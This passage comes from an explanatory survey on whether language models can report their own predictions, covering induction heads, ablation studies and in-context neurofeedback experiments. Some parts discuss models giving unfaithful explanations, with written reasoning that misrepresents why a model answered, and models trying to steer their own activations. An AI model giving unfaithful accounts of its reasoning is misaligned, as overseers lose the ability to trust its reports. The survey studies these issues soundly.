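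Because all 13 were base models, one of the demands may have been recognising that the prompt called for an answer. We can't tell from the gap whether a model had trouble with this or with working out the answer. A small gap means only that the two methods are about equally good at finding the correct word or sentence. They could do that in different ways, so a small gap doesn't show that a model is reporting its own probabilities.

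### Results from larger models

Later work has supported the claim about size, but not the claim that direct measurement is generally better. In Song and colleagues' grammar test, direct measurement was more accurate than asking the model when the model had fewer than 70 billion parameters, but less accurate when it had 70 billion or more.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* found a larger advantage for asking in some models of only 12 billion to 31 billion parameters. The study concerns which word a speaker would stress. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, it would be "senator", not "book". The study tested 17 instruction-tuned models on 282 pairs of sentences that differed only in the stressed word, and marked the stress in eight ways, including capital letters, bold and italics. Sentence probabilities beat chance in every model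 and beat the prompts in the smaller models. But the three best scores came from asking models to choose between sentences A and B. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% and 91.7% with two versions of the question, and Qwen3.5 27B scored 91.3%.

The proposed explanation is that these models rarely write bold type or capitals unless the conversation already contains some. Both sentences are then unlikely as outputs, and the difference between their probabilities is a poor guide to which is better. This should matter less when the model is asked to choose between them, because the odd formatting is already in the input. To test this, the study replaced the usual formatting with random strings of symbols around the stressed word, which no model would be expected to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for sentence probabilities. The choice between A and B was now significantly more accurate in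 12 of the 34 combinations of model and question, up from 5.

Small changes to the question still affected the results. For two of the Gemma models, only one of the two versions of the A-or-B question significantly outperformed sentence probabilities. Asking for a "Yes" or "No" about one sentence at a time generally did worse, and was close to guessing when the stress markers were random symbols.

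Sentence probabilities may be a poor measure of whether a model has learned how stress works in English, but they still matter for studying self-prediction because they determine which of the two sentences the model is more likely to write. A large model could therefore pick the better sentence when asked but be more likely to write the worse one.

### Misleading failures and successes

Researchers have drawn strong conclusions from language models' wrong answers. Hu and Levy describe one study that asked GPT-3 whether sentences with rare constructions were grammatical and concluded that it did not understand even common words. In another, the linguist Roni Katzir asked ChatGPT to compare two sentences and argued from the result that language models are poor theories of human language. Hu and Levy reply that a wrong answer can't settle such questions, because a model may assign the right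 probabilities and still be unable to use them in answering. They compare this to linguists' distinction between *competence* (what a speaker knows) and *performance* (what the speaker does on a particular occasion).

Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. A tired person who gets a sentence wrong may correct it after a rest, but a model's parameters and context determine its probabilities, so more time would not change them. This is true of any single prompt, but it does not show that a model that fails with one prompt will fail with another. Hu and Levy note that examples in the prompt or written reasoning can correct some errors. A wrong answer to one zero-shot question is therefore only weak evidence that a model can't report its predictions.

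A right answer can be just as misleading, because a model could complete the butterfly sentence from general knowledge without using its own probabilities. If a quirk of training made the model more likely to write "spots" than "wings" there, "wings" would still be better English but a false self-prediction. Items on which a model's habits differ from good English are therefore much more informative.

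In their prompts, Hu and Levy ask which word is most likely or best, never what the model itself would write, so a model can properly answer from general knowledge of English. Asking what "you" would produce makes the request clearer, but the model can still answer the same way. Song and colleagues found no sign that models had special access to their own probabilities.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* suggests why even a capable model's answers might differ from its probabilities. A language model has to interpret the text in its context as well as generate what follows, and it may not use the same knowledge for both. Asking the model about a sentence would then test comprehension, while measuring the sentence's probability would test production. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain how a model could be good at both but describe its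 own output unreliably.

### When the question is "why?"

Asking for a reason is riskier, because the experimenter has no list of probabilities to compare the answer with. Writers on AI-safety forums have argued that a model told to explain its reasoning produces a simulated explanation. People use text to record their thoughts and the events around them, so a model trained on text learns to write such records, and it may also learn a good deal about the processes behind them. The prompt determines what kind of record comes next. After "Explain your reasoning step by step", the most likely record is one that a person or an AI assistant would write in that situation. The reasons given are those of this imagined writer, and they need not resemble the network's own computation.

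On this view, a prompt could in principle get a model to describe its computation accurately. Writing such a prompt would be very hard, partly because the computation may be too long or complicated to describe in a short text.

Critics of the simulation argument usually reply that written reasoning can be part of the computation. Models do better on some problems when they write out the steps than when they have been trained to answer immediately, and the critics say this holds if someone paraphrases the steps or writes some of them by hand. Each step becomes context for the next, so the text helps produce the answer.

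Some critics also doubt that a modern chatbot is only imitating the writers in its training data. They argue that developers have trained it heavily to give correct answers, and that the processing behind those answers may also be at work when a user asks the chatbot about itself. That may be true, but a model can get maths problems right even if it can't accurately explain a choice it made without writing anything down.

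An experimenter can check the main reply by editing the steps. Suppose a model divides 846 by 6 in writing and gets the digits 1, 4 and 1. The experimenter changes the 4 to a 3 and lets the model finish. If it answers 131, the answer depended on the written digits. If it still answers 141, it either corrected the mistake or had another way of reaching the result. Replacing the steps with meaningless text of the same length would show whether the model needed their content or only the extra forward passes. But a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which Hu and Levy cite, found that even steps written before an answer can systematically misrepresent why the model gave it.

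For a single next token, the reply helps much less. If a model outputs "are" and then explains the choice, the explanation can't have influenced the forward pass that selected "are", because that pass had already finished. If the experimenter asks for the reason first, the word comes from $p(w \mid C, r)$, where $r$ is the written reason, instead of $p(w \mid C)$, the prediction we wanted to explain. The reason might then influence the new prediction even if it played no part in the original one.

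The simulation argument explains where a plausible reason could come from, but it doesn't show that the reason is false. "Because 'keys' is plural" could name a real influence on the verb even if the model was only imitating a grammar book. To tell a simulated explanation from a report, the experimenter needs to test an influence that human writers would rarely mention, such as a bias towards whichever option comes first. If the model mentioned this bias when it had affected the answer and not otherwise, that would be hard to explain as an imitation of what people usually write.

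## How do induction heads copy a prediction?

A language model often predicts a token because that token followed the same words earlier in the text, a reason people rarely give for their own word choices. In some small models, researchers have traced this copying to particular attention heads. With a suitable text, an experimenter can therefore know why a token became likely before asking the model to explain it.

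### What an attention head does

To carry information between positions, an attention head first computes three shorter lists from each position's list of numbers: the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. To update position $i$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the keys at $i$ and all earlier positions, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values:

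$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query or key. If the exponents for three positions were 4, 1 and 0, the positions would get 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% of the weight. The head then converts the average, $o_i$, back to full length and adds it to the list at position $i$.

An attention head's queries and keys determine where it gets information, and its values determine what information it passes on. A head could therefore attend to the right place and still pass on something useless. To copy a prediction, a head has to get both right, and it also depends on another head.

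### Completing a repeated string

If a prompt lists five random tokens, "fig tax owl rim jar", and then repeats "fig tax owl", nothing about English makes "rim" likely to come next, so a model that predicts it is almost certainly using the earlier copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads that does this.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
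|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | fig | tax | owl | rim | jar | fig | tax | owl |
| Mark left by the earlier head | none | fig | tax | owl | rim | jar | fig | tax |

A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer produces the marks. At each position, it attends to the previous position and adds a record of that position's token to the current one. Position 4 therefore contains "rim" and also carries the mark "owl".

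The induction head is in a later layer. At position 8, its query encodes the current token, "owl", while its keys encode the marks. The best match is position 4, so the head attends there. The value at position 4 encodes "rim", and adding it to position 8 raises the score of "rim" as the next token. Suppose all 65,536 tokens in a vocabulary started with equal scores and the head raised the score of "rim" by 12 (an invented figure). The probability of "rim" would rise from 0.0015% to about 71%.

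When the software adds "rim" to the text, the same steps at position 9 raise the probability of "jar". The circuit can repeat a long passage this way, one token at a time, even if the passage wasn't in the training data.

One layer isn't enough, because a head calculates each weight from only two positions, the current one and the one it might attend to. The weight on "rim" can't depend on the "owl" before it unless an earlier head has recorded that "owl" at position 4. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models. When they changed the design so that each key could include part of the key before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary, even one-layer models became much better at using earlier text. There is evidence that GPT-2 also uses another method, in which one head finds the earlier "owl" and passes on its position, and the induction head shifts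 that position forward by one.

A simple rule doesn't describe these heads completely. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports a test on two-layer models. He and his colleagues replaced each head's attention weights with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the model's predictions remained. The idealised version preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution and about 65% of the induction head's. For the induction head, matching the last two tokens instead of one preserved another 10%. Matching two tokens helps when "owl" has appeared twice, followed by different tokens, because "tax owl" may have appeared only once.

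### Recognising an induction head

In larger models, researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random strings, because tracing the circuit through the parameters is too hard. Olsson and colleagues require the head to attend to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated (*prefix matching*), and its output to raise that token's score (*copying*).

For a string of $s$ random tokens followed by a repeat of all but the last, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give the prefix-matching score as

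$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

In the example, $s$ is 5, and the term for $i = 3$ is the attention from position 8 to position 4. If a head put weights of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.75 on the four correct positions, its score would be 0.85. The copying score, which ranges from −1 to 1, compares how much the head raises the token it attends to with how much it raises all the tokens in the sample.

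Olsson and colleagues scored three heads from a model with 13 billion parameters that also did other things:

| What the head does in ordinary text | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text word for word | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps translate between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches lines that follow the same template | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The template head was tested on lines such as "January bird", each followed by a number for its type. To predict the number for "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. In similar texts, about 65% of its attention went to the correct places. Because the matching can be approximate, Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads might do much more than repeat text.

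Many later studies use only the prefix-matching score, but a head can attend to the right token without copying it. In an ordinary one-billion-parameter model, Şahin and colleagues found that two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the correct token. In a model they had trained to copy less, six of the ten did.

### What happens without them

*In-context learning* is any improvement a model gets from the text in its context, without a change to its parameters. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the gap in *loss* (the negative log probability of the correct token) between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Across 34 models, the gap widened suddenly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4. With a gap of 0.4, a model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, on a geometric average.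 Induction heads formed in the same short period.

Most of the predictions that changed were of repeated text. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and copying therefore favoured the wrong name.

This timing could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. They did not remove heads from their larger models, and they describe their evidence for those models as correlational.

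In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested two bigger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They disabled the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by replacing each head's output with its average output on other text. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten heads. As a control, they disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers.

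Some of their tasks used patterns that a model is unlikely to know from training. In the repetition task, a sequence such as "X H X H" has the label "Foo" and a patternless one such as "Z E W F" has the label "Bar". In a word task, the label depends on whether a pair consists of a fruit and an animal or a piece of furniture and a profession. Without examples the models got about 50% right, which is chance. These are the accuracies in per cent with ten examples:

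| Model and task | Intact | Without top 1% | Without random 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

On the repetition task, Llama-3-8B lost nearly all of the gain from the examples, while InternLM2-20B kept more than half. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of heads cut this improvement by 63.8% on a task about subjective and objective sentences, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film-review sentiment, the cut was 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. On hate speech detection,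 however, induction heads mattered no more than random ones.

They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. In the letter tasks, the blocked tokens were labels, line breaks and colons. When this attention was blocked in 1% of heads, accuracy on the repetition task was 65.3% in Llama-3-8B and 72.1% in InternLM2-20B, close to the figures for removing the heads entirely. This suggests that the heads matter because of where they attend, not because of some unrelated function.

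### Do they explain few-shot learning?

Some heads with high prefix-matching scores may also act as *function vector heads*, which produce a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital of this country". To find function vector heads, researchers take a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers, replace one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers for the same task, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

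Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by each measure hardly overlapped, but heads that scored high as function vector heads typically also ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile as induction heads, and vice versa. When they removed induction heads regardless of their function vector scores, few-shot accuracy fell, as other researchers had found. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

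They also got a different result with the older measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, this gap depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads. Olsson and colleagues could therefore be right about the gap but wrong about few-shot tasks.

Crosbie and Shutova did not spare function vector heads, so some of the damage they found may have come from those. Their blocking experiment doesn't rule this out, because a function vector head that reads the labels would lose its information too. The tasks also differ in a way that probably matters. "Foo" and "Bar" always appear in Crosbie and Shutova's examples, so the model can copy the answer once it finds a similar case. Yin and Steinhardt describe their test as one in which the correct answer is not in the prompt, where literal copying can't help. (Şahin and colleagues note,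 though, that some tasks in the collection that Yin and Steinhardt drew on have so few possible answers that the right one often appears in the examples.)

To address the dispute, Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model and ignored its errors on any token it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the preceding two tokens. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text. After 5,000 steps, the model completed repeated random strings 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for a model trained with errors ignored at the same number of randomly chosen positions.

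The model that copied less could still learn from examples. On 34 tasks such as naming a country's capital, its accuracy averaged 19.5% at the end of training, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples never contained the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%, so part of the ordinary model's success had come from copying. The effect was largest on three tasks with whole sentences, where the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%.

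Yin and Steinhardt saw many heads begin as induction heads and later become function vector heads, and they suggest that learning to copy helps a model develop the more abstract mechanism. Şahin and colleagues' results also weaken this idea, because their model developed function vector heads with far less copying. However, the model did not lose its induction heads completely, the accuracies are low, and most of the results come from a single training run.

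Induction heads may not work alone, even on copying tasks. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from small open models and compared the effect on a copying task with that of removing each of 24 random heads. The effect was significant in three models but weak or non-significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer, which processes each position separately, did about as much damage or more. The effects in GPT-2 may be small only because other heads did the removed head's job.

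The dispute is therefore mainly about tasks whose answers the model can't copy. Nobody disputes that induction heads help models continue repeated text, which is the case that matters most when asking a model about a copied token. However, all of these models are small compared with current commercial ones, and Yin and Steinhardt found that the balance between the mechanisms changed with model size.

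### Copying meanings and mistakes

Copying token by token doesn't explain how a model translates a word, because the translation may have a different number of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate *concept induction heads* that copy whole words. Llama 2 splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is repeated, an ordinary induction head at the repeated "w" attends to the "ax" in the earlier copy. A head that carries the whole word should also help predict its later tokens, so they looked for heads that raised the probability of a word's second token one step before the word began. These heads tended to attend to the end of the earlier copy, where previous work suggests that models gather the word's meaning.

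They then disabled each type in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without the token-level heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense strings, but it could still translate lists of words and give synonyms. Disabling the concept heads did the reverse. Copying ordinary English words still worked with either type disabled, because both types lead to the same result. The division was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

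Feucht and colleagues tested the concept route by itself by disabling 32 token-level heads and asking for exact copies. Llama-2-7b paraphrased the sentence it was given, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. An earlier passage can therefore affect the next token even if the output repeats none of its words, and an experimenter who looks only for exact repetition could miss this effect.

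Heads can also copy wrong answers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models examples with correct or incorrect answers and decoded a prediction from each layer. Early layers behaved similarly in both cases. After a certain layer, predictions became steadily less accurate when the examples were incorrect. They identified *false induction heads* in late layers, which attend to and copy the wrong answers in the examples. Removing these heads reduced the effect.

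However, disabling such heads permanently might be a bad idea. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that carry over a rule instead of a token, using example sums whose answers are all one too high. It found that the heads that carried over this error also helped with tasks where the examples were correct, including a cipher and addition in base 8.

### Copying in self-reports

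In these removal experiments, the researchers measured how well models predicted text or solved tasks. They did not ask any model to report on its own predictions, so any implications for self-reports are inferences rather than experimental findings.

A model can report its prediction correctly just by copying it from earlier in the chat. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". In the same chat, the user then asks which word it would produce after that text, and the prompt ends with the quotation. An induction head would match the final "cabinet" to the earlier one and raise the probability of "are", the word that followed it, without using any information about how the model made its first prediction. If other words separate the quotation from the answer, this simple match no longer works, but a head that matches more loosely might still find the earlier reply.

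A model can reasonably answer "Which word did you produce?" by reading the transcript, but this doesn't show that it could have predicted the word. Solved examples in the prompt create a similar problem if they contain the answer. The fall from 39.2% to 4.7% in Şahin and colleagues' sentence tasks suggests how much copying could inflate a score, although those tasks didn't test self-prediction.

Copying can also cause a wrong report. If the examples contain incorrect self-predictions, a head in a late layer might copy one even though earlier layers were tending towards the right answer. Halawi and colleagues' results make this plausible, so a failure after faulty examples would be weak evidence that the model lacked the information.

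Copying can also let experimenters ask a model for its reasons when they already know the right answer. Suppose a model predicts "rim" after "fig tax owl rim jar fig tax owl", and the experimenter asks why. The right answer is that "rim" followed "owl" earlier in the string. The experimenter can check this by changing "rim" in the string to "cup" or by disabling the induction heads. An explanation that "rim" fits the meaning of the preceding words would be unfaithful.

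A repeated string can reveal that a model gives false reasons for its prediction. But a correct explanation wouldn't show that the model has privileged access to its computation, because anyone can see that the string repeats. Nisbett and Wilson's readers were accurate about intelligence for the same reason, since outsiders could work out the answer too.

A harder test would use ordinary text in which grammar, meaning and copying all favour the same word. The experimenter could disable the induction heads, measure how far the word's probability falls in each text, and see whether the model mentions the earlier passage more often when the fall is larger. Disabling only the heads could underestimate how much copying contributes if *Reading Without a Reader* is right about feed-forward blocks.

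Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that an experimenter could change how a model copies a word without changing the text or the output. Llama-2-7b copied English words when either the token-level heads or the concept heads were disabled. The experimenter would have to restore all the heads before the model explained its choice, because disabling them might also damage the explanation. The model would also have to keep using the activations stored from the altered run, since recomputing them with the heads restored would erase any trace of the change.

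If the model gave the same reason every time, that reason would probably have come from the text or from general knowledge. A different reason for each route would be more interesting, provided that disabling random heads didn't have a similar effect. But Llama-2-7b is a base model, so the experiment would need a version that can answer questions. Even then, a model might detect the difference but be unable to describe it, because people have written very little about what it is like to copy a word by one route rather than the other.

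## What do examples in the prompt change?

Solved examples can raise a self-prediction score in ways other than copying. Suppose an experimenter tests whether a model can predict its own next verb. Each test text stops just before the verb, like "The keys to the cabinet", and the experimenter asks the model which verb it would produce. The experimenter puts ten solved examples before the question, each pairing a text with the verb the model produced there in a separate run. If the score rises, the examples could have helped for several reasons, most of them unrelated to self-knowledge.

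Examples in the prompt teach the model the answer format. A model that would have begun its zero-shot reply with "The next word would be" now gives only the verb. This improves the test by removing a task demand.

The examples also show how common each answer is. If seven of the ten verbs are "is", the model can do fairly well by always answering "is".

Examples in the prompt may teach the model a rule that links texts to answers. If the prompt pairs "The books on the shelf" with "are" and "The dog by the gate" with "is", the model can apply the rule that plural subjects take "are". Anyone who had read the same examples could do this, so a correct answer would not show that the model used information about itself.

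If the experimenter also puts the examples before the object-level prompt, they can change the prediction that the model is supposed to report. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" alone, the model gives "are" a probability of 0.60 and "were" 0.20. After several sentences such as "The books on the shelf were dusty", it might give "were" 0.70 and "are" 0.15 (invented figures). The answer "were" is then correct only if it is scored against the model's prediction with the examples included.

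### Guessing the common answer

Suppose there are 100 test texts, and the model's most probable verb is "is" for 70 of them and "are" for 30. This is how three ways of answering would score:

| How the model answers | Right on 70 "is" texts | Right on 30 "are" texts | Accuracy | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 35 | 15 | 50% | 50% |
| Always says "is" | 70 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
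| Makes some use of the text | 56 | 21 | 77% | 75% |

If the model picks at random zero-shot and always says "is" after the examples, its accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, even though it ignores the test texts. Ordinary accuracy also makes this strategy look almost as good as the last one. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, clearly separates the two strategies. So does Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for always answering "is" and 0.48 for the last strategy.

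Using five examples of each verb would stop the examples from revealing which verb is more common. But a model that favoured "is" for some other reason would still score 70% on these texts, so the experimenter also needs to balance the test items or report balanced accuracy.

### Labels made from activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used examples to test whether a model can report on its own activations, which are much harder to put into words than a verb. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, they made labels from the model's activations and asked the model to predict them. They adapted the method from *neurofeedback*, in which people see a score computed from their brain activity and try to change it.

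They used chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and a collection of first-person sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the activations in one layer over all the tokens to get a single list of numbers, $\bar h$. They then chose a direction $w$, which is another list of the same length, and calculated the label:

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot \bar h \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

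If each list had only two numbers, $\bar h = (2, -1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ would give a dot product of $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. The threshold $\theta$ is the median, so half the sentences get each label. If the median were 0.1, this sentence would get the label 1.

Ji-An and colleagues took one of the directions from a simple classifier they had trained to separate moral from immoral sentences by their activations. The others were *principal components*, directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and most of these had no clear meaning.

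The prompt was a chat in which the user repeatedly wrote "Say something" and each reply contained a sentence and its label. The instructions described the label as a score for "the activation of your brain" and asked the model to work out how the score was calculated. The researchers then compared the probabilities of "0" and "1" as the next token after a new sentence.

This test has no useful zero-shot version because only the examples show which direction the experimenter has chosen, whereas a model can understand a question about its next verb without examples. Scores should therefore improve with more examples whether the model is learning to read its activations or just learning which sentences get which label.

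In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose with the number of examples. It rose fastest and ended highest for the moral direction, and earlier principal components were easier than later ones. A classifier with direct access to the activations did much better than the model. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor their activations, but only a small part of them.

The two labels were equally common, so always giving the same answer can't explain these results. But the model could have learned a rule from the text. The labels from the moral direction correlate with whether a sentence describes moral behaviour, so the rule could be that kind acts tend to get a 1 and cruel ones a 0. This would also explain why the direction with the clearest meaning was the easiest.

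Ji-An and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming to have found abilities beyond those involved in ordinary learning from examples. In their view, the method's advantage is that it specifies exactly which internal quantity a model has to report. That is useful, but a model can predict a precisely defined internal quantity without observing it, just as a person can guess that someone who has just run upstairs has a fast pulse.

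### Predicting the labels without the activations

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated the test on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, with two controls. For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the classifier that defines it, which made the direction arbitrary. The labels in the prompt no longer followed the moral meaning of the sentences, but they still came from the model's activations, so a model that could read those activations could in principle predict them.

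Accuracy fell almost to the level that always giving the more common label would achieve. Singh and colleagues describe dividing the scores into two clusters instead of splitting them at the median. The clusters can differ in size, so this level can be above 50%. Singh and colleagues report similar results for the larger Llama and for a Qwen 2.5 model.

The drop suggests that the original success depended on the meaning of the sentences. It is weaker evidence that the model can't read its activations at all, because a model with limited access to them might report the moral direction correctly and still fail on an arbitrary one. An arbitrary direction may capture little of the variation in the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that such directions were harder to report.

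The other control avoids this problem because it doesn't change the labels. Singh and colleagues took labels based on the first principal component and trained simple classifiers to predict them from the *input embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. They averaged these lists over each sentence, so the classifiers had no information about word order or anything the layers compute. They trained the classifiers on 100 to 400 sentences, to match the number of examples in the model's prompt.

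The classifiers did as well as the model or better, so the model's score is no longer evidence that it used its activations. It might still have used them while the classifiers used the words, since different methods can produce equal scores.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a better version of the test might still show privileged access, but they argue that this wouldn't be enough for introspection in a strong sense. Everything a model does uses its activations, including labeling a film review as positive, which nobody calls introspection. They would therefore require a *second-order* process, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as that it produced an answer by guessing. This standard is stricter than the one Ji-An and colleagues set, and accuracy alone can't show whether a model meets it. The objection based on the input embeddings doesn't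 depend on this standard.

### Labels for competing answers

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) used labels that seem harder to guess from the text. One prompt attributes to Encyclopaedia Britannica the false claim that Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, then asks who manufactured it. The model reasons in writing and chooses between Fiat and the correct answer, Nissan.

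They wanted to measure how strongly each answer was present in the activations while the model reasoned. They took the activations at one position and inserted them into a separate run, in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentioned "Nissan", they counted Nissan as present at that position. *Belief Dominance* is the proportion of the tested positions and layers at which a name is present.

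Each model received 30 solved examples, ten each from the low, middle and high score groups, and had to predict the group for other questions without being told what the groups meant. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a second task, identifying what a pronoun refers to, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time, and Llama was not significantly better than chance.

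For the factual questions, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the input embeddings of just two names. One version used the subject and the false answer ("Infiniti QX" and "Fiat"), and the other used the two competing answers ("Nissan" and "Fiat"). The classifiers had no access to the rest of the prompt, including the claim about the encyclopaedia. The upper half of this table gives accuracy on the test questions as they came, and the lower half gives accuracy when the three groups were equally common:

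| Predictor | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 30 examples | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier, true and false answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Model, balanced test | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Classifier, subject and false answer, balanced test | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
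| Classifier, true and false answers, balanced test | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The classifiers outperform the model in every column. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up on something as simple as how common a name is, since earlier work links a name's frequency to how well models recall facts and how easily the context influences them.

Llama's best result, 0.54, falls to 0.39 on the balanced test. Its 30 examples were balanced, so Llama could not have learned from them which group was most common in the test, but it may have chosen that group more often anyway. For example, if 60% of the test questions belonged to the low group, a model that labelled 70% of those correctly but only 25% of the others would score 52% on the unbalanced test and 40% on a balanced one (invented figures). Random guessing, at 33%, is therefore too low a baseline for the unbalanced test.

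The comparison favours the classifiers in one respect, since they learned from 450 questions and the model had only 30 examples. The results show that the labels can be predicted from the two names about as well as the model predicted them, but not that an outsider could learn to do this from the same 30 examples. Giving those examples to a different language model would be a fairer test.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the model might be matching patterns in the text. They kept the text the same and added a representation of the false answer to the model's activations. They reasoned that this should change the predicted labels only if the model was monitoring its internal state. In Gemma, "high" predictions for the false answer rose from 17% to 47%, and "low" predictions fell from 54% to 20%.

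However, a model also uses its activations to match patterns in the text. If Gemma was guessing the label from how familiar the name "Fiat" is, adding a representation of Fiat would disturb that guess too. Singh and colleagues make essentially this reply, and it seems right. The experiment shows that the added activations influenced the answer, which would happen under either explanation.

### Scores as examples

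Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to change their activations instead of predicting labels. After the examples, the model had to write a new sentence that would get a particular label. The models could often do this, but the same doubt arises, because if sentences about kind acts have been labeled 1, the model only needs to write about another kind act. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the effect was much smaller.

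Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed the labelled examples. They told four Llama and Qwen models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they gave the model a score from a classifier that measured a property such as positive sentiment in the model's activations. Higher scores rewarded more positive activations in some sessions and more negative ones in others, and in a third set the scores were random.

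With film-review sentences, activations in the middle layer became more positive in all three kinds of session. Researchers who ran only one kind could have mistaken this drift for control. At the final turn, the difference between the positive and negative sessions was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of 120 tests, after correction for the number of tests. Half of the 120 tests measured the model's stated judgement of the sentence instead of its activations. The effects were small (below 0.5 standard deviations for the activations) and inconsistent, and 24 of the 45 significant results came from the film-review sentences. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not show reliable control.

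In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote sentences to raise or lower a score computed either from their own activations or from those of one of the other four. The researchers designed most of the scores to be hard to guess from the text, and scaled them so that 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of ordinary sentences. By the twentieth turn, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11, but both had moved the other models' scores by similar amounts. They had apparently learned from the earlier scores which sentences worked, which doesn't require access to the activations.

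When Baldelli and colleagues kept the sentence fixed, seven of ten models showed no control. In the other three, the gap between sessions for raising and lowering the score was 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points by turn 30. Since the text was the same each time, learning which sentences score well can't explain these gaps. Some models may therefore have access to their activations, but this access is far too weak to explain the large effects with freely written sentences. These experiments also test control rather than reporting, and a model could conceivably report a state it can't change.

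### Examples that favour one option

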